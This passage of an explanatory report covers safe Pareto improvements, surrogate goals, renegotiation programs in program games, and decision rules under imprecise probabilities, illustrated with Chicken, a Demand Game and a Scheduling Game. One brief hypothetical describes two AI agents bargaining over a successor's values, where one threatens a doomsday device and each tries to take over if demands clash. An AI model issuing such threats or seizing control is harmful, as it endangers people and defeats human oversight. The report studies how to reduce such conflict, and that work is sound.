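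The parties might still find a contract they both prefer if they disagree about what to expect from softened delegation. Suppose each parliament expects only 0.7 from its own commission under softened delegation. Both would rather sign a contract worth 1 each. If each expects 1.3, no such contract exists, because it would have to provide at least 2.6 in total. The parties can therefore find a joint alternative they both prefer to an SPI that removes all waste only if they are pessimistic on the whole, but one party might still prefer a commitment it can make alone even when they are not.

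Oesterheld and Conitzer think that players will often be unable to form the probabilities, since evaluating the game is the task they wanted to hand over. They compare the players' situation to Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities are unknown. In such a situation, they require that an improvement never leave a player wishing she had kept the default, though Alice may still come to wish that she had committed to Dare.

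### Splitting the decision in two

Suppose the commuter who had to choose between the bus and the train can bring coffee in a flask on either. She can decide to bring the flask before she knows anything about the traffic, because she will be better off with it whichever way she travels. She can then compare the bus with coffee to the train with coffee. But if only the bus serves coffee, deciding on coffee first means choosing the bus.

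This is the decision factorization that Oesterheld discusses as the second possible solution to the justification gap. In a sentence quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he writes that it is "important to first adopt surrogate goals" and only then to decide about other commitments.

The following short proof, which is new to this report, shows what the approach can establish. Let *O* be the set of the agent's original options, and let *f* turn each option *o* in *O* into an improved version *f*(*o*). The agent can choose any option in *O* or any improved version. Assume that at least one of these options is optimal, which must be true if there are finitely many.

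- If EU(*f*(*o*)) ≥ EU(*o*) for every *o* in *O*, some option of the form *f*(*o*) is optimal. Take any optimal option. If it is an improved version, nothing remains to be shown. If it is an original option *o*, then *f*(*o*) is at least as good, so *f*(*o*) is optimal too.
- If EU(*f*(*o*)) > EU(*o*) for every *o* in *O*, every optimal option has the form *f*(*o*), because each original option is worse than its own improved version.

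The strict inequality applies only to the original options. If the agent could keep improving each improved version forever, she would have no best option.

This is more than the SPI theorem could provide, because it reaches rivals such as the commitment to Dare. Suppose that Alice and Bob can arrange for any crash to cost 1 instead of 5, whatever instructions led to it. Alice can then commit to Dare with a softened crash. If *r* is the probability that Bob's side swerves in this case, the softened commitment is worth

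2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1.

In the version of the example where *q* is 0.9, and if *r* is 0.9 as well, Alice has these four options:

| | Crash costs 5 | Crash costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Commit to Dare** | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Softening improves both rows, so the best option is in the right-hand column. But that option is the softened commitment, which means an expected utility maximizer who accepts the case for softening still binds her representative to dare. The proof shows that she loses nothing by considering only the softened options, but she still needs her beliefs about Bob to choose between them.

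### Where the argument can fail

The proof assumes that *f* covers every option, but in the Demand Game it does not. The paired instructions soften the conflict only if both parliaments give them, so if Aliceland orders its commission to demand the desert whatever happens, it gets the war at full cost. This commitment has no softened version, so all that follows from such an *f* is that the best option is either softened delegation or something *f* leaves out. If Aliceland is certain that Bobbesia has already given the paired instruction, the commitment is worth −5 and softened delegation is clearly better, but Aliceland's belief about Bobbesia establishes this without any help from factorization.

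Extending the coverage of *f* can make the result less informative. A contract for both players to swerve never leads to a crash, so softening leaves it unchanged. Setting *f*(*o*) = *o* for this contract satisfies the weaker inequality, and the contract then counts as an option of the form *f*(*o*). In the extreme case, *f* leaves every option unchanged. The inequality still holds, but the result is then only that some option is optimal. How much the result narrows the choice therefore depends on how much *f* changes the options.

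Another danger is that *f* changes how Bob's side responds, so that *r* is lower than *q*. The softened commitment is better than the unsoftened one only if *r* is above (7*q* − 4)/3, so *r* can fall below *q* only by less than 4(1 − *q*)/3. When *q* is 0.9, *r* must exceed about 0.77, a margin of about 0.13. When *q* is 0.99, the margin is about 0.013. The better a commitment works, the less reason Alice has to soften it, because she expects few crashes and needs Bob's side to keep fearing them.

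Bob's side might well fear softened crashes less. Suppose that Bob's representative suspects the commitment is a bluff and thinks Alice's representative will swerve with probability *d*. If a crash costs 5, he does better to dare only if *d* is above 5/6. If he counts it as costing 1, *d* only has to be above 1/2. Softened delegation deals with this by having the representatives play as though a crash still cost 5, and the softened commitment would need the same arrangement to keep *r* equal to *q*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a similar ideal, in which the agent responds to threats as she did before she adopted the surrogate goal.

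This is hard to get exactly right because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the threatener or the target will usually lack perfect knowledge of how attractive the different threats are. The target then faces a trade-off between deflecting threats and keeping a good bargaining position. If softening shifts the other side's behaviour even slightly, *f*(*o*) may be worse than *o* for some options, and the proof no longer applies to those options.

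Softening may change what Alice chooses next even if Bob's side responds exactly as before. Suppose *q* and *r* are both 0.6 and Bob shares all of Alice's beliefs.

| Option | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain delegation | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Commitment to Dare | −0.8 | −2 |
| Softened delegation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Softened commitment to Dare | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Softening benefits both players whether Alice delegates or commits. But softening both options switches her choice from delegating to committing, which leaves Bob with −0.4 instead of the −0.2 he would have had without softening. When *q* and *r* are equal, this switch happens if they lie between about 0.53 and 0.69. The proof still holds for Alice, whose best option is a softened one, but Bob is no longer guaranteed to be at least as well off as he would have been without softening.

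### Why soften first?

The order of the stages makes no difference to an agent who can see all her options and their values. Alice can decide whether to soften before or after she decides whether to commit, and the best of the four combinations stays the same. Splitting the choice also gives no special support to softening. In the earlier table, with *q* and *r* at 0.9, softening is better whether Alice delegates or commits, but committing is also better than delegating however bad a crash is. Someone who wanted to defend commitments could therefore ask "commit or delegate?" first and get an equally clear answer.

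Committing is better only if *q* and *r* are high enough, but softening is better at any value of *q*, as long as *r* equals *q* and there is some chance of a crash. Alice can therefore decide to soften while she is still unsure about the rest. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents in this position, who don't yet know which program they will want to use after thinking more. An agent who might run out of time, or whose successors will do the rest of the thinking, has a good reason to secure the improvement early.

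Saving effort is another reason. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describes how people and institutions choose a strategy for making decisions, such as a rule or a presumption, to reduce the burden of deciding case by case and the risk of error. "Always soften crashes" could be a sensible rule of this kind for somebody who faces many disputes and rarely finds that softening weakens her position. But a rule that saves effort can still give the wrong answer in a particular case. An agent who has already worked out that *r* will fall to 0.7 while *q* stays at 0.9 gains nothing by ignoring her calculation, since the softened commitment would be worth 1.1 to her and the unsoftened one 1.3.

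It also matters whether Alice evaluates a single step or a whole plan. Work on automated planning normally compares plans by their expected values and cites classical decision theory in support. The philosopher John Pollock argues that this way of choosing plans is incompatible with the classical theory, and that a defence of it must therefore begin with objections to that theory. If Alice compares whole plans, "soften, then commit" is one of four, and the split disappears. If she evaluates softening as a single step, its value depends on what she predicts she will do afterwards. With *q* and *r* at 0.6, she will go on to commit, so she should expect 0.8 from softening and Bob should expect −0.4.

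Some accounts use the two stages only as a way to describe the choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk presents the model of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé as though agents first picked a transformation and then a program, but notes that the original model has no separate first stage. With surrogate goals, the stages do happen in sequence, and their order affects what an agent demands. If she adopts the surrogate goal first, whoever later sets her demands cares about the threats they may provoke. She has little reason to moderate her demands if she sets them first, knowing that any threats will soon be aimed at something harmless.

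The same device would remove the reversal in Chicken. Suppose that Alice softens first and leaves the choice between delegating and committing to somebody who counts a softened crash as −5. With *q* and *r* at 0.6, that person values softened commitment at −0.8 and softened delegation at −0.2, the same values as without softening, and chooses to delegate. Alice and Bob then get 0.6 each. By her true utilities, Alice would get 0.2 more by committing, so she would not choose this arrangement if Bob agreed to soften regardless. But if he will agree only on condition that she doesn't use the softer crash to bargain harder, softened commitment is not available to her. Her best option without his agreement is to delegate without softening, which gives her −0.2 instead of 0.6.

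## Will each player want the improvement when others can respond to it?

An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it and otherwise plays as before. But each player decides for herself whether to adopt it, and the others may play differently if she does. So Alice can accept that *f*(*p*) is better for everyone than *p* and still refuse to take part, just as Bob may refuse to soften the crash unless Alice promises not to exploit the change.

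### Three reasons to refuse

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda of 2026, names three risks that might put a player off:

- The others take part in the SPI and bargain harder because of it.
- The others don't take part, and bargain harder against a player who is willing to.
- Everyone wants an SPI, but they insist on different ones.

Chicken shows how serious the first risk can be. Suppose a crash costs each driver *c*, and the other payoffs stay the same. In the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize, each dares with probability 1/(1 + *c*) and has an expected payoff of *c*/(1 + *c*).

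| Cost of a crash | Probability that each dares | Probability of a crash | Expected utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the drivers adjust to the milder crash in this way, both end up worse off. Softened delegation avoids this because the representatives play as though a crash still meant a loss of 5, but Alice has to be confident that Bob's side will do this. According to DiGiovanni, the natural remedy is to agree to an SPI only if the other side won't bargain harder as a result. He makes this condition more precise and calls it "participation independence".

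That remedy doesn't address the second risk, because a player who stays out of the SPI has accepted no conditions. Suppose Bob refuses to soften, takes Alice's willingness as a sign that she is afraid of a crash, and orders his representative to dare. If her representative still dares half the time, her expected payoff is −2.5 instead of the −0.2 from plain delegation, so she would have done better to hide her willingness.

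The third risk is what Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. Alice might propose that any crash count as a win for her, giving her 2 and Bob 0, while Bob proposes that it count as a win for him. Either proposal is better for both than −5, but if both insist on their own, a crash still gives them −5 each. Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest that a player could accept whatever SPI the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. This helps if exactly one player does so, though she may get little of the gain. If both players wait to accept the other's demand, someone still has to make one.

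### Programs that can read each other

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé look for conditions that remove all three risks. The players play an ordinary game, called the base game, through programs. Each player simultaneously submits a program that takes the other's program as its input and returns an action, so the programs *p*₁ and *p*₂ produce the actions *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁).

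An early example is R. Preston McAfee's 1984 program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because the other's program would then defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the program game, though not of the ordinary game. Programs can also simulate each other instead of comparing code, as Oesterheld discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Two such programs might never finish if they are poorly designed, and DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé follow most of the literature in assuming that every program halts against every other.

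The setting is idealized, but people can already make some commitments that depend on others' commitments. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé mention contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, and climate bills that would bind a country only if other countries passed suitable bills.

Most work on program games uses Nash equilibrium, which leaves out the situations SPIs are meant for, where players misjudge each other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore use *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player submits the program with the highest expected utility given her possibly mistaken beliefs about the other's program.

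### A meeting that nobody attends

Their example is the Scheduling Game. Suppose Alice and Bob each use an AI assistant to arrange a meeting with the other. Alice prefers slot 1 and Bob prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet at slot 3 than not meet. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
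| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Alice thinks that Bob has submitted one of two programs. With probability *g*, his program gives way if her code is "always slot 1", choosing slot 1 in that case and slot 2 otherwise. With probability 1 − *g*, it is "always slot 2". If she submits "always slot 1", her expected payoff is 3*g*. If she submits anything else, both of Bob's programs choose slot 2, so she can get at most 1. She should therefore submit "always slot 1" if *g* is above 1/3.

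Bob may reason the same way about Alice. Both then insist, and they don't meet. Neither has made a mistake in maximizing expected utility. Being able to read each other's code didn't help, because each expected the other to read it and give way.

### Renegotiation

A *renegotiation program* has two parts. One is a default program, which can be anything the player might otherwise have submitted. The other is a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for every player and, for at least one outcome, better for somebody. In pseudocode, it works like this:

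```
Input: the other player's program

1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      outcome = result of my default against the other's default
3      if both functions give the same replacement for outcome:
4          play my part of the replacement
5      else:
6          play my part of outcome
7  else:
8      play my default against the other program
```

In the Scheduling Game, both players could use a function that replaces every failed meeting with slot 3. Alice's default is still "always slot 1" and Bob's "always slot 2". These defaults clash, so both functions choose slot 3, and each player gets 1 instead of 0.

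The replacement only has to be better than the outcome it replaces, and it can still be bad. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a half share, and the other demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, the agents make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, each tries to take over without the device.

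If both players use the same function, adding it to their programs is an SPI by construction, because line 4 only ever replaces an outcome with one that is at least as good for both. Whether Alice would choose to add it is a separate question. Let *p* be any program she is considering, and let *p*′ be the same program with a renegotiation function wrapped around it. Three things can happen, depending on what Bob submits:

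- Bob's program doesn't renegotiate. Alice's *p*′ then acts as *p* would have acted.
- Bob's program renegotiates, but the two functions give different replacements. Both programs play their defaults.
- The two functions give the same replacement. Alice gets at least as much as she would have got from the defaults.

So *p*′ is never worse for Alice than *p*, and its expected utility is at least as high whatever probabilities she assigns to these cases. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé add that a player who expects the same utility from both will choose to renegotiate. Therefore, for every subjective equilibrium in which somebody doesn't renegotiate, there is another with the same beliefs in which everyone does.

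The first two cases require Alice to be certain that whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate, Bob's program will respond to *p*′ exactly as it would have responded to *p*, and so won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate. Her own default must likewise treat Bob's renegotiation program as it would treat the default inside it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé find it implausible that anyone would punish a program that treats him no differently.

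However, players can easily violate the assumption by accident. Read literally, Bob's program gives way to "always slot 1" only if Alice's code matches those words. If she wraps a renegotiation function around her program, the code no longer matches, so Bob's program chooses slot 2 and she gets 0 instead of 3. The proof applies only if Bob wrote his program to ignore the wrapper.

The proof works for any renegotiation function, so it does not address the third risk. Alice's function might replace a failed meeting with slot 1, and Bob's might replace it with slot 2. Each would be right to prefer renegotiating this way to not renegotiating, but they still wouldn't meet.

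### Agreeing on an improvement

To deal with the selection problem, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let each program announce a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both players. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

The players must settle on the same selection function, much as they must settle on a programming language. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that neither player has a reason to care which function they use, because players can produce any given outcome under any selection function by adjusting their sets. If the function tends to favour Alice, for example, Bob can remove the outcomes he doesn't want it to pick.

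If the players can also use lotteries over the slots, the possible payoffs in the Scheduling Game fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). The efficient outcomes lie on the side between (3, 1) and (1, 3), where the payoffs add up to 4. The lowest payoff on that side is 1 for both Alice and Bob, which gives the point (1, 1), the payoffs from meeting at slot 3. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this point the *Pareto meet minimum*. In general, it gives each player the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome.

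The idea comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied players who talk before a game. He showed that in bargaining problems, such players get at least these payoffs if they know each other's strategies, but not necessarily if they can be mistaken about them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé want the same guarantee for players who can be mistaken.

Adding (1, 1) to her set might lower Alice's payoff. Suppose she would otherwise accept only (2, 0.8), a lottery that gives Bob slightly less than his lowest efficient payoff. If Bob accepts only (1, 1), adding it raises her payoff from 0 to 1. But if he accepts both, the selection function may pick (1, 1), which lowers her payoff from 2 to 1. So she needs a set that depends on Bob's program and includes (1, 1) in the first case but not the second.

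The general rule starts from the outcome *a* that Alice's program would have reached against Bob's without any addition. Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the players' payoffs at the Pareto meet minimum. Alice adds every outcome *b* such that

*u*₁(*b*) ≥ max{*m*₁, *u*₁(*a*)} and *u*₂(*b*) = max{*m*₂, *u*₂(*a*)}.

So she accepts any improvement that gives her at least *m*₁, as long as Bob gets no more than the larger of *m*₂ and what he would have had anyway. If they would have failed to meet, *a* is (0, 0), and she adds all the points from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Bob follows the same rule and adds all the points from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two lines meet at (1, 1), so the players are certain to have at least one replacement in common.

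Neither player loses by making the addition, as long as it doesn't lead the other player to choose a less generous set. If Bob's set contains none of the points Alice added, the result is the same as before. If it contains some, the overlap has grown only by outcomes at least as good for both players as *a*. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé require the selection function to be "transitive", which means that such additions can't make the selected outcome worse for either player.

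Their main theorem applies to any subjective equilibrium in which at least one player gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. If every player makes the addition, the result is again a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and everyone gets at least the Pareto meet minimum. The proof extends to any number of players.

It relies on two assumptions about beliefs. The first is the earlier assumption about punishment, applied to programs that announce sets. The second is that if Alice's addition changes Bob's set at all, it only leads him to add some of the same points. The argument for the second is that none of her new points is both better for Bob and worse for her than *a*, so he has nothing to gain by becoming less generous.

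The theorem also relies on how players break ties. Alice could add only her favourite outcome, (3, 1), which would also be at least as good for her as adding nothing. If Bob added only (1, 3), they would still fail to meet. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reply that Alice can then make the full addition on top of (3, 1) without losing anything, and that it is reasonable to expect players to prefer the larger set when they think they would do equally well with either. If Alice is sure that Bob will accept (3, 1), that preference is her only reason to add (1, 1).

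### Why renegotiation guarantees no more

The players may stop at (1, 1) even though both would be better off at (2, 2). Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will almost certainly accept (3, 1). If she also accepts (2, 2), the selection function may pick that instead, leaving her with 2 rather than 3. She could accept (2, 2) only against programs that refuse (3, 1), but that would give Bob a reason to refuse (3, 1). So she offers him no more than 1. If Bob likewise thinks that Alice will almost certainly accept (1, 3), he does the same, and the best outcome that both accept is (1, 1).

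More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider programs that renegotiate repeatedly, with the result of each round serving as the default for the next. Each player may believe that the other's offers will rise from round to round until she gets nearly everything she wants, which gives her reason to keep her own offers small. In the Scheduling Game, for example, if each player offers the other a gain of 0.01 in each of ten rounds, they move only from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that in bargaining problems of this kind, for any number of rounds, some beliefs that satisfy their assumptions leave the players arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum, even though both gain in every round.

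The value of the guarantee depends on how bad the worst efficient outcome is. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), a more accessible account of the same results by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, the theorem rules annihilation out. The paper also describes a war that would cost each side 50, fought over a territory worth 100, where the worst efficient outcome for either side is to let the other have everything.

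| Game | Payoffs if demands clash | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| War over a territory | −50, −50 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | −5, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand Game | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

In the Demand Game, the theorem guarantees the players no more than they get from war. If Aliceland sends an army against an undefended Bobbesia, the payoffs are 5 and −5. This outcome is efficient, because no other outcome gives Aliceland 5 and Bobbesia more than −5. The lowest efficient payoff is therefore −5 for each country, the same as its payoff from war. Softened delegation, by contrast, turned war into an outcome worth 1 to each. The players might also renegotiate to something better than war, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. In general, it protects players from a conflict that is worse than surrender, so it doesn't help a player who thinks surrender is just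 as bad.

### Rival options as programs

The theorems about renegotiation bear on the justification gap because the default inside a renegotiation program can be any program. Macé and colleagues note that it could even be an instruction to a representative rather than a computer program. In the Demand Game, an unconditional commitment to demand the desert had no softened version. Under renegotiation, even an unconditional commitment has an improved version, which makes the same demand and behaves differently only when the other side also renegotiates.

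Alice's options in Chicken show what this achieves. Suppose that she and Bob would both replace a crash with a lottery that leads to a crash with probability 1/6 and to both swerving with probability 5/6. The lottery is worth 0 to each, which is the guaranteed payoff. If Alice has the same beliefs about delegated play as before, *q* is 0.9, and Bob is certain to renegotiate, her options have these values:

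| | Without renegotiation | With renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Commit to Dare** | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Renegotiation improves both rows, so her best option is in the right-hand column. This conclusion doesn't depend on treating delegation as special, and the commitment to Dare has now been compared with the SPI. As with decision factorization, however, the comparison doesn't determine which row she should choose. She should commit to Dare and be willing to renegotiate. The theorems therefore support adding renegotiation to whatever she does, but they don't specifically support softened delegation.

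The values in the table also take Bob's choice of program as given. If a crash is worth 0 to each player, Bob gets 0 from either action when Alice dares, and he gets 2 from daring and 1 from swerving when she swerves. So once he expects her to renegotiate, he has no reason to submit a program that swerves. The same is true for Alice, and if both always dare, each gets 0. This is better than the −0.2 that Alice expected from plain delegation, but worse than the 5/6 that each driver expects when both randomize in ordinary Chicken.

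This is consistent with the theorems, which compare Alice's programs under fixed beliefs about Bob's. They show that she has no reason to refuse renegotiation given what she expects of him, but not that the players will do better when everyone expects renegotiation than when nobody has heard of it. DiGiovanni's rough intuition is that the fallback is safe to offer because it is no better for the other player than conceding completely, so it creates no perverse incentive. Bob indeed never gains by fighting a player who is certain to dare, but with the fallback he no longer loses by it either. The fear of losing was what kept him from daring against a player who might swerve.

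The analysis also leaves out some options, such as refusing to enter the program game or keeping one's code secret. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé leave for later work whether players would take part at all and what happens if they can't read each other's code precisely. A player who has such an option still has to compare it with the best renegotiation program.

### If one player moves first

The theorems assume that the players commit independently. According to Macé and colleagues, this requires each player either to believe that her choice is negligible evidence about what the others will choose, or to disregard such evidence. Causal decision theorists meet the second condition because they judge an act only by what it causes. Two copies of the same AI system might meet neither, since each could reasonably expect the other to choose as it does.

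The order of moves also matters. Suppose Alice publishes her commitment to Dare before Bob submits anything. If she won't renegotiate, he does best to swerve, and she gets 2. If she will renegotiate to the lottery worth 0, Bob gets 0 whether or not he swerves, so she gets 2 only if he breaks the tie by swerving. She could restore his incentive to swerve by offering a slightly worse fallback, but then she would no longer be offering the guaranteed payoff.

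DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs a more careful check. He wants to extend the analysis to agents who broadcast a commitment early to influence others. He also mentions, more speculatively, advanced AI systems that could respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé raise the further complication that a first mover who offers to renegotiate may reveal something about herself that the second mover can use.

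### Would anyone punish the offer?

The assumptions about beliefs have drawn more criticism. One objection, which DiGiovanni credits to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, concerns how much detail players consider when they set their demands. The argument against punishment assumes that Bob examines exactly how Alice's program would respond to his. He might instead use a cruder test, such as whether she uses SPIs at all, because he fears that she could exploit a program that responds to fine details. If he opts out of SPIs and demands more from anyone who uses them, Alice faces the second risk again.

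Finnveden's other objection is to the design of the program that announces sets, which the paper calls Algorithm 2. The version with the full addition offers the Pareto meet minimum to any player who uses such a program, however little else that player will accept. Players can exploit an unconditional fallback like this, and DiGiovanni now says Algorithm 2 should be reworked.

The Scheduling Game shows how the exploitation would work. Suppose Alice would accept (2, 2), and Bob thinks there is a 60% chance she would also accept (1, 3). He can settle for (2, 2) or hold out for (1, 3).

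| Bob's choice | Bob expects, without Alice's fallback | Bob expects, with Alice's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Settle for (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Hold out for (1, 3) | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Without the fallback, Bob settles because holding out would get him either 3 or nothing. The fallback replaces the nothing with 1, so he holds out. Alice then gets 1 whether or not she accepts (1, 3), when she could have had 2. By adding the fallback, Alice has made Bob's set less generous, which the second assumption about beliefs rules out. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the original Algorithm 2 gives players a reason to doubt this one.

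The proposed repair is to make the fallback conditional. Alice would add (1, 1) only against a program that doesn't become less generous because of the addition. Bob would then get nothing if he held out and she refused, so he would go back to settling. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but still has to be confirmed formally. A comment on the post by Macé and colleagues calls a similar repair promising but expresses little confidence that it works. The post originally called the assumptions about beliefs "mild", but *Update for readers*, a July 2026 revision of the post, calls them "arguably strong".

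### Checking what the other would have done

The repair relies more heavily on the remaining assumption. To tell whether her addition made Bob's program less generous, Alice must verify both how his program responds to hers and how it would have responded without the addition. In a program game she can work this out from the code. DiGiovanni warns that agents who can't check such counterfactual behaviour precisely may fear that others will exploit their offers, which brings back the first risk.

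Outside the model, checks this precise will often be impossible. A country can read another's treaty but can't test how its foreign ministry would act in different circumstances, and an AI system's behaviour can be hard to predict even with access to its code. DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could replace the check. If Bob gives his AI system a surrogate goal and delegates the bargaining to it entirely, Alice might only have to verify that the goal has changed. This would work only if Bob had not fixed the demands before changing the system's goal.

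## What follows if the agent cannot settle on one probability?

If Alice can't check how Bob's side would respond to a commitment, she may be unable to say how likely Bob's side is to swerve. Suppose she finds any value of *q* from 0.6 to 0.95 reasonable and has no grounds for picking one. Expected utility then gives her no single answer, because committing to Dare is worth −0.8 if *q* is 0.6 and 1.65 if *q* is 0.95. Her other beliefs haven't changed, so softened delegation is still worth 0.6 and plain delegation −0.2.

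Philosophers and statisticians describe such an agent with *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability assignments instead of just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. Every member of Alice's committee prefers softened delegation to plain delegation, so one might hope that a decision rule for imprecise probabilities would select the SPI.

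Four such rules are well known. Let *M* be the set of probability assignments, and let EU_μ(*a*) be the expected utility of option *a* under one assignment μ in *M*.

- *Maximality* permits *a* unless some single option *b* has EU_μ(*b*) > EU_μ(*a*) for every μ in *M*.
- *E-admissibility* permits *a* if there is at least one μ in *M* for which EU_μ(*a*) ≥ EU_μ(*b*) for every option *b*.
- *Maximin expected utility* selects the option whose lowest expected utility, min EU_μ(*a*) over *M*, is highest.
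- *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of *a* under μ is the expected utility of the best option under μ minus EU_μ(*a*).

If *M* contains only one assignment, all four rules come down to maximizing expected utility.

### Permission without a requirement

The statistician Peter Walley gave maximality its name in this field, but the idea is older. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Sen (1997) points out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is merely not worse than any other. An agent who can't rank all her options may have several maximal options and no optimal one.

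Alice is in that position. Softened delegation is better than plain delegation at every *q* in her range, so maximality rules out plain delegation. But softened delegation is better than the commitment only when *q* is below 0.8, so maximality allows her to choose either of those two.

Imprecision does not settle the choice in favour of the SPI. If Alice were indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. If she can't compare them, a slightly better version of one may still be incomparable with the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Plain delegation and the commitment were already incomparable. Softening adds 0.8 to the value of delegation, which is too little to settle the choice because the value of the commitment varies by 2.45 across Alice's range.

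E-admissibility, introduced in Levi's *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974), gives the same verdicts here. Softened delegation is best when *q* is 0.7, the commitment is best when *q* is 0.9, and plain delegation is never best. Levi allows further considerations, such as security against bad results, to decide among the E-admissible options. Alice could choose softened delegation on this basis, but her reason would then be that it is secure.

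### When a third option changes the verdict

The two permissive rules can disagree once there are three options. *Maximality* lets the agent use a different probability assignment for each rival, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, while E-admissibility demands one assignment under which the option holds up against all of them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the difference with an event whose probability lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75:

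| Option | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it doesn't | Range of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| *g* | 0 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| *h* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Maximality permits all three, since none is better than another throughout the range. But *h* is never the best of the three, because at every probability either *f* or *g* is worth at least 0.5. E-admissibility therefore rules out *h*.

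Now add a default that pays 0.3 in either case, and suppose that *h* is an SPI on it. Then *h* is better than the default under every belief, but it is not the best option under any belief. So E-admissibility can rule out an SPI, even though it would permit *h* if the only alternative were *f* or the only alternative were *g*.

In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) defends this result with a similar example. A gamble *G*₁ pays 55 if a hypothesis is true and −45 if it is false, *G*₂ pays the reverse, and refusing both pays 0. The probability of the hypothesis may be anything from 0 to 1. Refusing is never best, since each gamble is worth 5 at even odds, and one of them is worth more at any other odds. If the payoffs are 45 and −55 instead, each gamble is worth −5 at even odds, so refusing is best at those odds. Maximality permits all three options in both versions. Levi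 objects that the rule compares options only in pairs and so does not reflect a difference that matters. In the first version, an agent who suspects that there is a correct probability, but doesn't know it, can be sure that refusing is a mistake.

Maximality can also rule out *h* if the agent has a coin. Tossing it to choose between *f* and *g* has an expected value of 0.5, which is better than *h*, whatever the probability of the event. Walley proved that the two rules agree when the option set contains every such lottery and *M* is convex and includes its boundary. Levi replies that people rarely have every lottery available, and that if they always did, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options.

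The coin has become important in recent online debate about imprecise beliefs. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted to a forum on effective altruism, presents maximality as a natural extension of expected utility maximization. One argument against relying on maximality alone is that an option like *h* is a poor choice even for someone who hasn't thought of the coin, since a better option exists. A counterargument is that an option nobody has identified can't make another one impermissible. The agent also needs a reason to stick to the plan after the coin has landed, because she then has to take *f* or *g*, and she prefers neither of them to *h*.

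This does not rule out either of Alice's two remaining options in Chicken. Softened delegation is her only best option at *q* = 0.7, and the commitment is her only best option at *q* = 0.9. A lottery's expected utility is an average of its options' expected utilities, so no lottery over her options can beat either one at that probability. Both permissive rules therefore allow her to adopt the SPI or reject it.

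### Rules that make a choice

Maximin and minimax regret do select a single option. The table gives the figures for Alice's original range and for a narrower range of 0.75 to 0.95.

| | Lowest expected utility, *q* from 0.6 to 0.95 | Largest regret, *q* from 0.6 to 0.95 | Lowest expected utility, *q* from 0.75 to 0.95 | Largest regret, *q* from 0.75 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delegation | −0.2 | 1.85 | −0.2 | 1.85 |
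| Softened delegation | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| Commitment to Dare | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

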